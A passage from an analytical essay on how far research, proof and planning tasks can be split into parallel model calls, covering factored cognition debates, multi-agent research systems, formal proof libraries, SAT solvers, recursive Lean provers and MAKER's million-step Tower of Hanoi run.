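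But Wu and colleagues also gave each call the earlier summaries from the same level, to provide context from earlier in the story. The summary of section 100 then has to wait for the other 99, and the chain is 102 calls long. A designer could instead have 100 calls list the characters and main events in each section, merge the lists in one more call, and include the merged list in every call that writes a summary. That takes 212 calls, with a chain of five. The summaries would be worse if the list left out something that mattered later.

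Reppert and colleagues worked at Ought on Elicit, an assistant for people who search the scientific literature. They wrote programs that split a question about a paper into several model calls, and compared them on new papers with programs that split the question less:

| Task | Accuracy with less splitting | Accuracy with more splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
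| Judge how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

Most of the improvement came from helping the model use long texts, which doesn't require a long chain. A simple program for the placebo task finds the most relevant part of the paper, then extracts the description from it. If a separate call rates each of 100 paragraphs and another reads the best ones, the program makes 102 calls, including the top-level call, but its longest chain is three calls.

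Although the finished tree was shallow, writing the programs was a much more sequential job. The researchers ran a program on papers for which they knew the right answers, checked a record of its calls to find the step that had failed, repaired that step and ran the program again. They couldn't choose the next repair until they had seen the result of the last one.

Even in a shallow tree, a worker can combine good answers badly. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which a language model that had answered all of a question's sub-questions correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

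Human readers have also done some shallow work of this kind. In an experiment Ought reported in 2020, each participant saw only one step of a structured argument about a film review, and not the review itself. Together, the participants could tell some of the invalid arguments from valid ones because at least one of them noticed an implausible step.

### Research agents that work side by side

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead model that plans a search and usually sends three to five assistants to work on parts of it in parallel. The lead model's instructions suggest one assistant for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. In a comparison, each assistant makes 10 to 15 tool calls, such as web searches. Four assistants therefore make up to 60 calls in total, but no more than 15 have to happen one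 after another, and there is only one level of delegation.

Anthropic reports that working in parallel cut its research system's time by up to 90% on complex questions. On the company's own test, the system scored 90% higher than a single model, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the gain may have come from using more tokens, regardless of the tree's shape.

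The example Anthropic chose was also extremely broad. The system had to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, and a single model failed when it searched for them one by one. Anthropic warned that tasks with many dependencies between assistants were a poor fit for the system.

Moonshot AI's count of critical steps for Kimi K2.5 measures how much such a system gains from running assistants in parallel. For each stage, it adds the directing model's steps to those of the slowest assistant, then sums over the stages. Suppose there are three stages, and in each one the directing model takes one step and launches ten assistants, nine of which need five steps and one of which needs 15. The system takes 183 steps in total, but only 48 are critical, so it finishes about four times as fast as it would if every step ran in turn. If the slow assistants also needed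 only five steps, the speedup would be more than eightfold.

Moonshot reported a gain of similar size. On broad searches, its system needed between a third and a little under a quarter of the critical steps a single agent needed to do equally well. This saving is far smaller than the hundredfold saving that 100 assistants could offer if they split the work perfectly with no waiting.

The recursive language models described earlier show why the number of levels is a poor measure here too. In the original experiments, the top model could call other models, but those could not call any others, so there was only one level of delegation. But the program waited for each call to finish before starting the next. A run with 100 independent questions therefore took as long as a chain of 101 calls, whereas sending the questions together would have taken only as long as a chain of two.

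All these systems mainly search for or read existing material. Their results are good evidence that such work can be split into many parallel parts, but they provide little evidence about investigations whose answers have yet to be discovered.

### Waiting for the world

Many investigations have to wait for something other than a call, such as a crop that takes months to grow or a large model that can take weeks to train. Having more people think about the problem does not shorten these waits.

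Suppose a project needs eight experiments in a row, each taking 21 days and followed by two days of analysis to decide on the next one. The project takes 184 days. If copies of a fast model did the analysis 30 times as quickly, the project would still take more than 168 days.

Running experiments in parallel helps when the researcher can list them in advance. Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest of 63 voltages at which a component fails, and a component that fails at one voltage also fails at all higher ones. If she runs one test at a time and halves the range with each, she needs six rounds. If she runs seven tests at a time, she needs two rounds, or 14 tests. If she runs all 63 at once, she needs one round.

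This works only if she has enough components and equipment. Training runs that each need a company's whole computing cluster have to run one at a time, even if researchers planned them all on the same day. A researcher who doesn't yet know what is wrong with her model also can't list 63 settings to try.

The other option is to replace the slow experiment with reasoning from existing data. In the transit outline, costs are predicted from comparable projects instead of by building both systems and waiting ten years. This gives an answer much sooner, but its accuracy depends on how good the comparison is. In some fields, the only way to check the comparison is to run the slow experiment.

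### What economic models assume

Economists who model research rarely count chains. Many of them use a single number for how much is lost when more people work at the same time. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine that an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In one of their estimates, the pace of progress is proportional to

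(*n*^λ × *s*)^α,

where *n* is the number of researchers, *s* is how fast they think, and the supply of computers for experiments stays the same. They set λ, the penalty for working in parallel, to 0.6. They set α, the importance of researchers' labour relative to computing power, to 0.5.

Thirty times as many researchers then make progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), and researchers who think 30 times as fast make progress 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). Together, the two changes speed up progress by a factor of 15. After comparing this estimate with surveys and other methods, Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 for their simulations, with a range from 2 to 32.

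The simulations combine the two exponents into one, with a median of 0.3 and a range from 0.15 to 0.6. Doubling parallel labour therefore speeds up progress by 23% at the median, and by 11% to 52% across the range. The evidence for these numbers is weak. Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for the value of λ, and they describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In an online debate, a commenter guessed from a handful of projects he had worked on that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

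We couldn't infer the length of a project's chain even from an accurate λ, because researchers can lose time by waiting for one another, duplicating work, or sitting in meetings. Davidson and Houlden explain the penalty by saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month, which is an example of waiting. But they also call it "stepping on toes", a phrase economists often use for duplicated effort. Better coordination could reduce duplication, but it wouldn't shorten work that has to be done in sequence.

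A power law also sets no minimum time for a project. If a project has 10,000 hours of work, including a chain of 1,000 hours, no team can finish it more than ten times as fast as one person could. But with λ at 0.6 and no limit on equipment, the formula predicts that 100 people would work 16 times as fast and 1,000 people 63 times as fast. If the chain were only ten hours long, the formula would underestimate the speedup, because 100 people could finish about 90 times as fast as one. The penalty may be reasonable as an average over many projects, but it's unreliable for any particular one.

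### Can short calls build up understanding?

The best argument for shallow research trees is that much research consists of finding, checking and comparing things, which copies of a model can do more easily than people can. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies have no office politics or conflicting preferences, and that organisations often outperform individuals despite both. Ten copies that do only 10% better than one would still give the model something to learn from.

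In the critique that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, Yudkowsky asks about work that depends on understanding. He imagines agents that run for one day each, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to learn algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of them, working in sequence, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about how slopes change. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for an engineer to use it without knowing calculus. He suspected that the agents could invent it only by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program that did understand it, and then nobody inside the system could tell whether that program was using the method for good or ill.

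Christiano replied that they should settle this by running the experiment. He thought such systems could do things that looked even harder to him, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder. He said they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped they could find simple tasks on which their predictions differed. He also conceded that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes.

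In the comments, the proposal's defender added that people can distribute anything they can formalise. On this view, intuition lets a mathematician quickly reach a conclusion that she could also reach slowly through many small formal steps. This is a good answer for existing calculus, because textbooks spell out the rules and a worker can apply one without knowing the rest. It's a weaker answer for inventing calculus, because there are no rules to hand out yet. According to a later analysis of the factored cognition hypothesis, people also improve their concepts and their ways of splitting up problems as they learn, and a worker who starts fresh each time can't do this unless somebody writes the improvements down.

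Another reply relies on the tree's size. A tree 99 levels deep in which every asker has two helpers contains about 10^30 calls, but its longest chain is only 100 calls if each asker sends one round of questions. Such a tree could search through enormous numbers of candidate ideas without needing the insight that leads a person to the right one. The search itself could be shallow, but someone has to recognise a good idea. Someone could test a new way of training networks by checking whether it improves the network, although they would have to wait for the training run. There is no quick test for a new concept that pays off only after years of further work.

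John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly humans split up problems. He accepted that some work divides very well, as on an assembly line. But he worried that a plan to solve alignment by decomposition has to split every sub-problem that comes up, so it would fail if there were even one that nobody could split.

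One critic answered that successful start-ups employ many people, which would make no sense if extra workers added nothing. Wentworth thought that success causes hiring more often than hiring causes success, and noted that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. Both could be right, because a company can profit from thousands of extra workers even if a few people had to make its central discovery together.

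Wei Dai, another participant, objected that companies are a poor model for HCH because their employees have different interests and good coordinators are expensive, while HCH consists of copies of one person and has unlimited free labour. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared the same goals. He also expected persuasive but mistaken messages to spread up the tree, since each asker passes on what convinces her. A third participant suggested spending 90% or even 99% of the work on coordination and oversight. That would make the tree 10 to 100 times as large, and it would also lengthen the chain wherever an asker had to wait for a check before continuing.

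In late 2018, Ought ran an experiment close to the kind of test Christiano wanted, asking programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in a relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed over the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. On one problem, 41 players took turns for a total of nearly seven hours, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end because nobody had time to find it.

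One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the full ten minutes reading it. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So good notes can make up for some missing understanding, but somebody has to understand the problem well enough to write them. The players were inexperienced, and Ought thought they might have improved with practice. The puzzles were also far too small to show whether notes could replace months of accumulated understanding.

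## How deep proof tasks are

A computer can check a mathematical proof once someone has written it in a formal language, a test that much other research lacks. The length of the chain of calls depends on how much of the work remains. A team may have a written proof to check or a list of lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a larger one) to prove. If it has only the theorem, it must also find out which lemmas would help.

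### Five lemmas about the square root of two

The classic proof that no fraction equals √2 fits into five statements:

| Label | Statement | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | An odd number times an odd number is odd | nothing |
| B | If *n*² is even, *n* is even | A |
| C | Any fraction can be rewritten so that its top and bottom are not both even | nothing |
| D | If *p*² = 2*q*², then *p* and *q* are both even | B, for *p* and again for *q* |
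| E | No fraction squared equals 2 | C and D |

The longest path has four statements: A, B, D and E. If nobody could reuse a lemma, D would need two separate proofs of B, each with its own proof of A. The tree would then have seven calls instead of five, but its longest path would still have four.

Once someone has written down all five statements, they can be proved at the same time. One person can prove D assuming B while another proves B assuming A. A sixth call collects the proofs and confirms that no lemma depends on itself, since two false lemmas could otherwise support each other. This takes six calls with a longest chain of two, as does checking five written proofs. Even a thousand lemmas, each depending on the one before, would need a chain of only two, because every checker already has her inputs in writing.

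Someone who starts with only E may find the lemmas one at a time. She supposes that (*p*/*q*)² = 2 and sees that *p*² is even, but she can't continue without B. Trying to prove B leads her to A. She has no reason to want C until she sees from D that *p* and *q* would both have to be even. People who had never seen the proof would struggle to propose all five lemmas in one round. If she began by studying the decimal digits of √2, she would also take steps that aren't in the finished graph.

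Proving lemmas in parallel risks wasted work. If a lemma is false, somebody has to restate it, and perhaps the lemmas that rely on it, before another round can begin.

Mathematicians already organise large projects this way. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes leanblueprint, a tool in which a team writes out its lemmas and marks which ones each proof will use. Teams that write proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, have used it for several major projects, including one on Fermat's Last Theorem. In another project, an AI prover worked through such a graph of lemmas from the bottom up. A prover can take the lemmas in any order once their statements are fixed, but starting at the bottom can reveal a false lemma before anyone works on the results that need it.

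### What the depth of a library measures

Libraries of formal proofs record every earlier result that each theorem uses, so we can measure their longest paths exactly. In one such library, Metamath Proof Explorer, *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999) proves that 2 + 2 = 4, where 2 and 4 are complex numbers constructed from set theory. The project's website gave the longest path from this theorem back to an axiom as 184 layers.

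Anarcocap-socdem (2024), in *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, ran Metamath's counting tool and got a path length of 84. Mario Carneiro, a Metamath developer, explained that the library's maintainers had since separated the basic properties of the real numbers from their construction. The tool now treats those properties as axioms and stops counting when it reaches them. This reorganisation made the path much shorter without any new idea about arithmetic.

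The tool found that the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 depends on 619 theorems, with 12,178 proof steps in total. If every use of a theorem had to repeat its whole proof, as in the Fibonacci tree, the total would be about 5.9 trillion steps, about 480 million times as many.

The number of theorems a result depends on is a poor measure of how hard it is to prove. According to Wolfram Cloud's *Metamathematics 82 empirical*, the irrationality of √2 depends on 3,948 Metamath theorems, although its main argument fits into the five statements above. The prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out and is far harder to prove, depends on 8,735. Much of each total presumably consists of the same basic theorems about logic, sets and numbers.

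Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean, is much bigger. In a snapshot from February 2026, Li and colleagues counted 308,129 declarations, mostly theorems and definitions, in 84 layers (the match with Metamath's 84 is a coincidence), an average of about 3,700 per layer. The graph of the library's 7,563 files is deeper, with a longest path of 153 imports and an average of 49 files per layer.

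The files form longer paths because importing a file makes everything in it available, even if the importing file needs very little of it. The median import uses 1.6% of the declarations in the imported file. The longest path runs from a file about prime numbers to a small tool that checks how Mathlib's folders depend on one another, though the tool has no bearing on prime numbers.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, found a longest path of about 300 layers in a snapshot from October 2025. They counted 463,661 elements, including some that Lean generates internally. The difference from 84 probably comes mostly from which elements each study counted, since the snapshots are less than four months apart. So a library has no single depth that we could use as the length of a mathematical argument.

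The chain needed for checking is shorter than any of these numbers. In Li and colleagues' graph, only about 16% of the arrows link one theorem to another. Most of the rest lead from theorems to definitions and notation, and the Lean compiler inserted about three-quarters of all the arrows automatically. Nearly 44% of the arrows come only from proofs, so a checker doesn't have to wait for them once the statements are fixed. The remaining arrows come from what the statements mention, and a checker can read those definitions without waiting for a proof.

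Each check still involves some sequential work. To determine whether two expressions mean the same thing, Lean may have to replace a term with its definition, then replace the terms in that definition, and so on. Li and colleagues measured how many definitions such a chain can contain. The median was 7 and the maximum was 60, much less than the depth of the library.

The individual pieces are also small. Of the proofs that people wrote as a list of commands, 69% had at most three commands. Aksenov and colleagues found that the typical length of an entry stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens at every depth in the library. But when they recursively replaced every term with its definition, the largest entry grew to about 10^104 symbols. Short calls can therefore handle very deep mathematics if each one can look up earlier results and somebody has already divided the material well.

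Library depth is a poor guide to how many serial steps a discovery took, and it can be too high or too low. People knew that 2 + 2 = 4 long before anyone constructed the complex numbers from sets, so the library's long path to that fact has little to do with how people learned it. For harder theorems, the library may leave out most of the steps that led to the discovery.

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it had a gap that took about a year to repair. He later said he had realised that the obstacle to his current method was exactly what he needed to rescue an older method he had abandoned. A graph of the finished proof's lemmas would leave out the failed attempt, even though Wiles needed it to find the repair.

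### Turning a written proof into a shallow tree

A Frege proof is an ordinary proof in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each line is an axiom or follows from a few earlier lines by a fixed rule. In the 1990s, Jan Krajíček showed how to turn any Frege proof into a tree, in which each line is used at most once to derive another. The tree's height grows only with the logarithm of the number of lines in the original proof, and its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the original proof's size.

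Suppose a proof has 64 lines, and let Sₙ be the statement "the first n lines are all true". S₁₀ implies S₁₁, because line 11 is an axiom or follows from some of the first ten lines. We can prove all 64 such implications separately. We then join neighbouring implications, so that "S₁₀ implies S₁₁" and "S₁₁ implies S₁₂" give "S₁₀ implies S₁₂". After six rounds of joining, we have a proof that S₀ implies S₆₄. S₀ is true because it covers no lines, so all 64 lines are true, including the last.

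Each small implication also requires steps to pick out the right lines from a long "and" statement. If we bracket the statement evenly, the number of steps to reach any line grows logarithmically with the number of lines, so the whole tree stays shallow.

The drawback is that the statements get long, because S₆₄ contains the full text of all 64 lines. For a proof of 1,000 lines with 20 symbols each, the implications alone would take up about 40 million symbols, compared with 20,000 in the original. Copying every reused lemma can produce a far larger increase.

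The method resembles the tables described earlier for combining neighbouring steps, but it doesn't require trying every possible message, because the written proof already contains the right ones. Since it needs a written proof, it doesn't help anyone find one. It also doesn't guarantee a small tree for 2 + 2 = 4 in Metamath. As Carneiro explained, a Metamath theorem is a template that later proofs reuse with different expressions in place of its variables, whereas the lines of a Frege proof are fixed.

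### How far SAT solvers' proofs can run in parallel

A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions called clauses, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false". Engineers use SAT solvers to search for faults in circuit designs. When no values satisfy all the clauses, a modern solver derives new clauses from the old ones until it reaches a contradiction. The derived clauses form a proof that no solution exists.

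These proofs use resolution, a rule that allows only clauses as lines. A statement such as "S₁₀ implies S₁₂" isn't a clause, so Krajíček's method doesn't apply. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 2011 that for some contradictory problems with *n* variables, every resolution proof has depth at least roughly *n*/log *n*. A depth of *n* is always enough, because a solver could try both values of every variable in turn, but that proof might have 2^*n* branches.

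In *Resolution and Parallelizability* (2013), Katsirelos, Sabharwal and colleagues asked how much parallel computing could speed up the proofs that solvers actually find. They modified a solver called Glucose to record which earlier clauses each new clause came from, then ran it on 300 problems from a 2012 competition, all without solutions. It produced usable records for 164 within 5,000 seconds. They dropped ten of these because they were too easy, which left 154.

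For each proof, they calculated how quickly different numbers of processors could derive the same clauses if a scheduler knew the entire graph beforehand. Finding the best schedule is very hard, so they used a simple method whose schedules never take more than twice the minimum time.

A typical proof was about 500 layers deep and had severe bottlenecks, where a layer contained a single clause on which every deeper clause depended. Extra processors could make no progress beyond that clause until the solver had it.

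On a proof of about 100,000 clauses from a planning puzzle, the calculated speedup was nearly proportional to the number of processors up to about 64, and adding processors beyond 1,024 barely increased it further. Across the 154 proofs, efficiency fell sharply beyond 128 processors. For one proof from a cryptography problem, the speedup could be at most 100-fold, and reaching that limit would take more than 1,024 processors.

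Dividing a proof's size by its depth gave far more optimistic limits on speedup than the calculated schedules did, often in the hundreds or thousands. Katsirelos and colleagues compared both measures with the real speedups of a solver that ran eight differently configured copies of Glucose and shared about 5% of the clauses they learned. The depth-based limits had a correlation of 0.25 with the real speedups, against 0.51 for the calculated schedules. The shape of a proof therefore matters, but the schedules explain only about a quarter of the variation in speedup.

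Real solvers did much worse than the schedules allowed. In a 2011 competition with 32 processor cores, the best parallel solvers achieved an average speedup of only about three times. Katsirelos and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the proofs. The bottlenecks in those proofs support this explanation for very large numbers of processors, but with 32 cores, most of the loss must have another cause. The schedules assume that the clauses needed for the final proof are known in advance, whereas a running solver has to search for them and derives many useless clauses.

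Biere (2019), in *Parallel Computing*, also lists deep proofs as a reason for low speedups. He suggests that useless sub-tasks and pressure on the computer's memory may explain why extra threads made a solver slower in some cases.

Each graph came from one proof that one solver happened to find, and computing the smallest possible depth was impractical, so these measurements don't show that the problems themselves need deep proofs. Katsirelos and colleagues suggested building solvers that look for proofs with more parallel structure, even if they run more slowly on a single processor.

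Later work has often split the problem before solving it. In cube-and-conquer, one program fixes the values of a few well-chosen variables in every possible way, and ordinary solvers then handle each case separately. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method to show that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red or blue contains three numbers of the same colour with *a*² + *b*² = *c*².

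"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" describes a proof that split the problem into about a million cases and solved them in two days on 800 cores. The full proof took up about 200 terabytes. An even split into a million cases needs only 20 levels of yes-or-no choices, and the remaining depth is the longest chain of steps in the hardest case. The method works well only if the split makes every case much easier than the original problem.

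Even checking a SAT proof can be hard to do in parallel. A common file format lists the derived clauses in order without recording which earlier clauses each one came from. A checker that tries to skip unnecessary clauses has to work out these dependencies as it goes, so the work is hard to split among processors.

### Twenty-two million implications

Some mathematical projects are almost entirely parallel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a collaboration that set out to learn which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. Each law concerns an operation that combines two things into one, as addition does. One law might be that the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, and another that the operation always returns its first input. Each law might imply any of the other 4,693, which gives 22,028,942 questions.

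The project began in September 2024 and had formal answers to every question by 14 April 2025. About 8.2 million of the implications are true and 13.9 million are false. By the project's tally, contributors directly proved about 10,700 of the true implications and refuted about 587,000 of the false ones. The rest followed from combining these results, so only about one answer in 37 needed its own proof or counterexample.

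If law 1 implies law 2, and law 2 implies law 3, then law 1 implies law 3. A single counterexample can settle even more questions. If an operation satisfies 1,000 of the laws and breaks the other 3,694, then none of the 1,000 implies any of the 3,694, which settles 3,694,000 questions.

If all the direct answers came in one round, combining them would add at most 13 more rounds. Joining implications end to end doubles the number of links covered each time, so 13 rounds are enough to connect any two of the 4,694 laws that a path links. But nobody knew at the start which 600,000 questions would be enough. Contributors could either ask all 22 million at once or use early answers to decide which questions were still worth asking. Automated tools settled most of the questions quickly, but some of the last ones needed new constructions, so the project's finish date depended on the hardest questions.

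*Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) applies the same approach to a related problem. It adds the associative law, which says that (*x* + *y*) + *z* equals *x* + (*y* + *z*), to various sets of other laws. An automated prover proved a minimal set of implications, and the remaining implications between single laws followed from simply combining these. Some implications needed several laws as premises, so the researchers also had to prove a minimal set of those.

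### Provers that split their own goals

People chose the lemmas or the questions in all these examples, but some recent AI systems choose lemmas themselves. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines a general-purpose reasoning model with a smaller model, called the prover, that was trained to write Lean proofs. The prover first makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If they all fail, the reasoning model looks up relevant theorems in Mathlib, writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean outline with unproved subgoals.

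Lean can check this outline before anyone proves the subgoals by temporarily accepting each one as true. If the outline passes, proofs of all its subgoals will complete the theorem. Each subgoal becomes a separate statement that includes any facts it needs from earlier subgoals, so different calls can work on them in parallel.

The prover makes four attempts at each subgoal. If those fail, the reasoning model judges whether the subgoal is true and provable. If it isn't, the system revises the outline. Otherwise the reasoning model tries to write a short proof, making up to six attempts with up to six rounds of correction each. If these fail, the system splits the subgoal as it did the original theorem, up to a maximum recursion depth.

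A hard subgoal can use 41 calls before the system splits it. The prover's four attempts can run in parallel, but the judgement and up to 36 rounds of writing and correcting run in sequence, so the chain can be 38 calls long. Making a new outline adds about six more calls, even if it needs no corrections.

Suppose every outline has five subgoals and the system needs all of its allowed attempts at every level. We can then estimate the size and chain from these limits:

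| Levels of splitting | Total calls | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 215 | 45 |
| 2 | 1,270 | 89 |
| 3 | 6,545 | 133 |
| 4 | 32,920 | 177 |

Each extra level multiplies the total by about five but adds only 44 calls to the chain. If every outline is sound, these figures are pessimistic, because the prover solved a large share of subgoals directly. A false subgoal could make the chain longer than in the table, because the system would have to start over with a new outline and its subgoals.

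On miniF2F, a collection of school and competition problems, splitting worked better than letting the prover make thousands of independent attempts:

| Prover | 4 attempts | 8,192 attempts | With Hilbert and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 74.6% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without chain of thought | 61.3% | 75.0% | 98.4% |

Hilbert also solved 462 of 660 problems (70%) on PutnamBench, a collection based on a difficult competition for university students. The best publicly available prover models had solved about 13%.

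These gains don't come from recursion alone. Hilbert also uses a strong reasoning model, a search of Mathlib and repeated corrections, all of which could help without a deeper tree. Varambally and colleagues argue that earlier systems struggled because they could split a theorem into subgoals but couldn't split the hard subgoals further. Testing how much each extra level helps would require changing the maximum depth while keeping the models and the number of calls the same.

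When Varambally and colleagues replaced Hilbert's reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the system's score with Goedel-Prover fell from 99.2% to 90.8%, slightly below the prover's own result with 8,192 attempts and no splitting. A recursive system therefore depends heavily on a model that can propose useful lemmas.

*Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes another prover that splits theorems recursively and searches for useful existing results. Its developers arrived at this design independently of Hilbert and regard the similarity as support for the approach. But competition problems are a limited test of finding lemmas, because setters choose problems that a well-prepared student can solve in a few hours with known mathematics.

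## How deep planning and engineering tasks are

The length of a plan shows how much somebody has to do, not how long the planner has to think. She may be able to work out many of the actions at the same time, so a very long plan, like a very long proof, can come from a short chain of reasoning.

### A million moves in twenty steps

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

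To solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi by decomposition, the asker writes down the move of the largest disk and delegates the rest. One helper lists the moves that take the other 19 disks to the middle peg, and another lists the moves that take them from there to the third peg. The asker can send both questions in one round because she already knows where the 19 disks start and finish each time. The helpers split their questions in the same way, down to a single disk. Each call adds exactly one move, so the tree has 1,048,575 calls, but its longest chain is 20 calls.

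A chain of two calls is also possible, because a move's number is enough to work out the move. For example, we can halve 1,000 three times before reaching an odd number, so move 1,000 moves the fourth-smallest disk. That disk has already moved 62 times. In a puzzle with 20 disks, it cycles from the first peg to the third, then to the middle one, then back to the first. After 60 moves it is back on the first peg, and two more take it to the middle one, so move 1,000 takes it to the first. A million workers could each work out one move this way at the same time.

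However quickly a player gets the plan, carrying it out at one move per second takes 12 days, because only one disk can move at a time.

### Following the plan without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can complete a very long chain of steps without an error, using the same 20-disk puzzle. Its system, MAKER, handles each move separately, using GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contains a strategy for the whole puzzle, the positions of all the disks, and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new positions, which become the input for the next step. In earlier tests, where a single model had to write out the whole solution, success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

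A model that is wrong once in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes in a run of about a million moves. MAKER therefore samples each move several times and accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. It also discards responses that run past 750 tokens or break the required format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in those cases.

Suppose each response is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong responses agree on one alternative. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right move wins with probability

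1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a flawless run:

| Lead required | Model wrong on 1% of moves | Model wrong on 0.1% of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 votes | Almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |

The vote lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Votes on the same move can run in parallel, so voting makes a long chain more reliable without making it much longer.

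MAKER got every move right. Three votes were enough for most moves, although one needed 18 rounds. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but on some moves the first two responses were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding suspicious responses made these cases fewer.

Voting works best on small steps. If the model makes a mistake on 1% of moves, two responses that each list 1,000 moves will rarely agree. 1,000-move steps would make the run about 23,000 times as expensive, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

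The experiment is good evidence that errors need not stop a long chain when each step is small and the right answer is the most likely one. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the researchers put the strategy in the prompt to separate carrying out a plan from devising it. The positions of 20 disks also fit into 32 bits, so a program can check whether two responses match exactly. Pages of notes, like those the programmers passed on in Ought's relay, are much harder to vote on.

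MAKER's algorithm works through the moves in order, which would take 36 days at three seconds per move. The puzzle doesn't need such a long chain, because the strategy determines the correct positions before every move, so the calls can run in parallel. Meyerson and colleagues used this to measure error rates on a random sample of moves, which they queried in batches.

### When actions have uncertain results

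Planning is harder to do in parallel when the planner can't be sure what an action will lead to. The standard model of such planning is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. A plan is a rule that gives an action for every state.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan is P-complete, so the hardest cases probably can't be solved in a short chain of steps. They also showed that a parallel computer can find the best plan quickly if each action has only one possible result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning in Markov decision processes as an example of a problem that shallow circuits probably can't solve.

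A courier crossing a city illustrates why uncertainty makes such a difference. Her trip has 64 stages, and she could be at any of ten places after each. If travel times are fixed, the planner can make a table for each stage, listing the quickest time from each of the ten places to each of the next ten. Combining neighbouring tables in pairs then takes six rounds.

Now suppose some roads may be closed, and the courier finds out only when she gets there. She can no longer choose where she ends up, so a table of quickest times between places doesn't describe her options. With two roads to choose from at each of the ten places in a stage, there are 1,024 possible rules for one stage and over a million for two. Working backwards from the destination takes far less computation than comparing all the rules. The planner can deal with all ten places in a stage at once, but only after working out the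 expected times from the next stage, so the whole plan takes 64 rounds.

An approximate plan may need fewer rounds. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, a reward 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003% of its value. About 100 rounds are then nearly enough, however long the plan is.

These methods also require a list of all the states. An engineer looking for a fault in a program usually doesn't have one, so she runs a test and uses the result to decide what to do next. She could plan for every result in advance, but ten tests with four possible results each can end in 1,048,576 ways.

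### Teams of agents on six kinds of task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI agents gain from working in teams. They tested up to nine models on each of six sets of tasks, alone and in four types of team. In one type, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without checking them. The others had a coordinator, discussions between agents, or both. Every setup had the same tools and the same limit on total turns.

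The table gives the average success of a single agent and how much it changed, relative to that figure, with the best and worst types of team:

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
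| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions divided well. A coordinator could send one agent to look through company filings, another to read news about regulation and a third to assess the effects on the company's operations, then combine their findings.

In one crafting task, making a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful. Teams also used more tokens than a single agent, ranging from 58% more when the agents worked separately to 515% more when they had both a coordinator and discussions.

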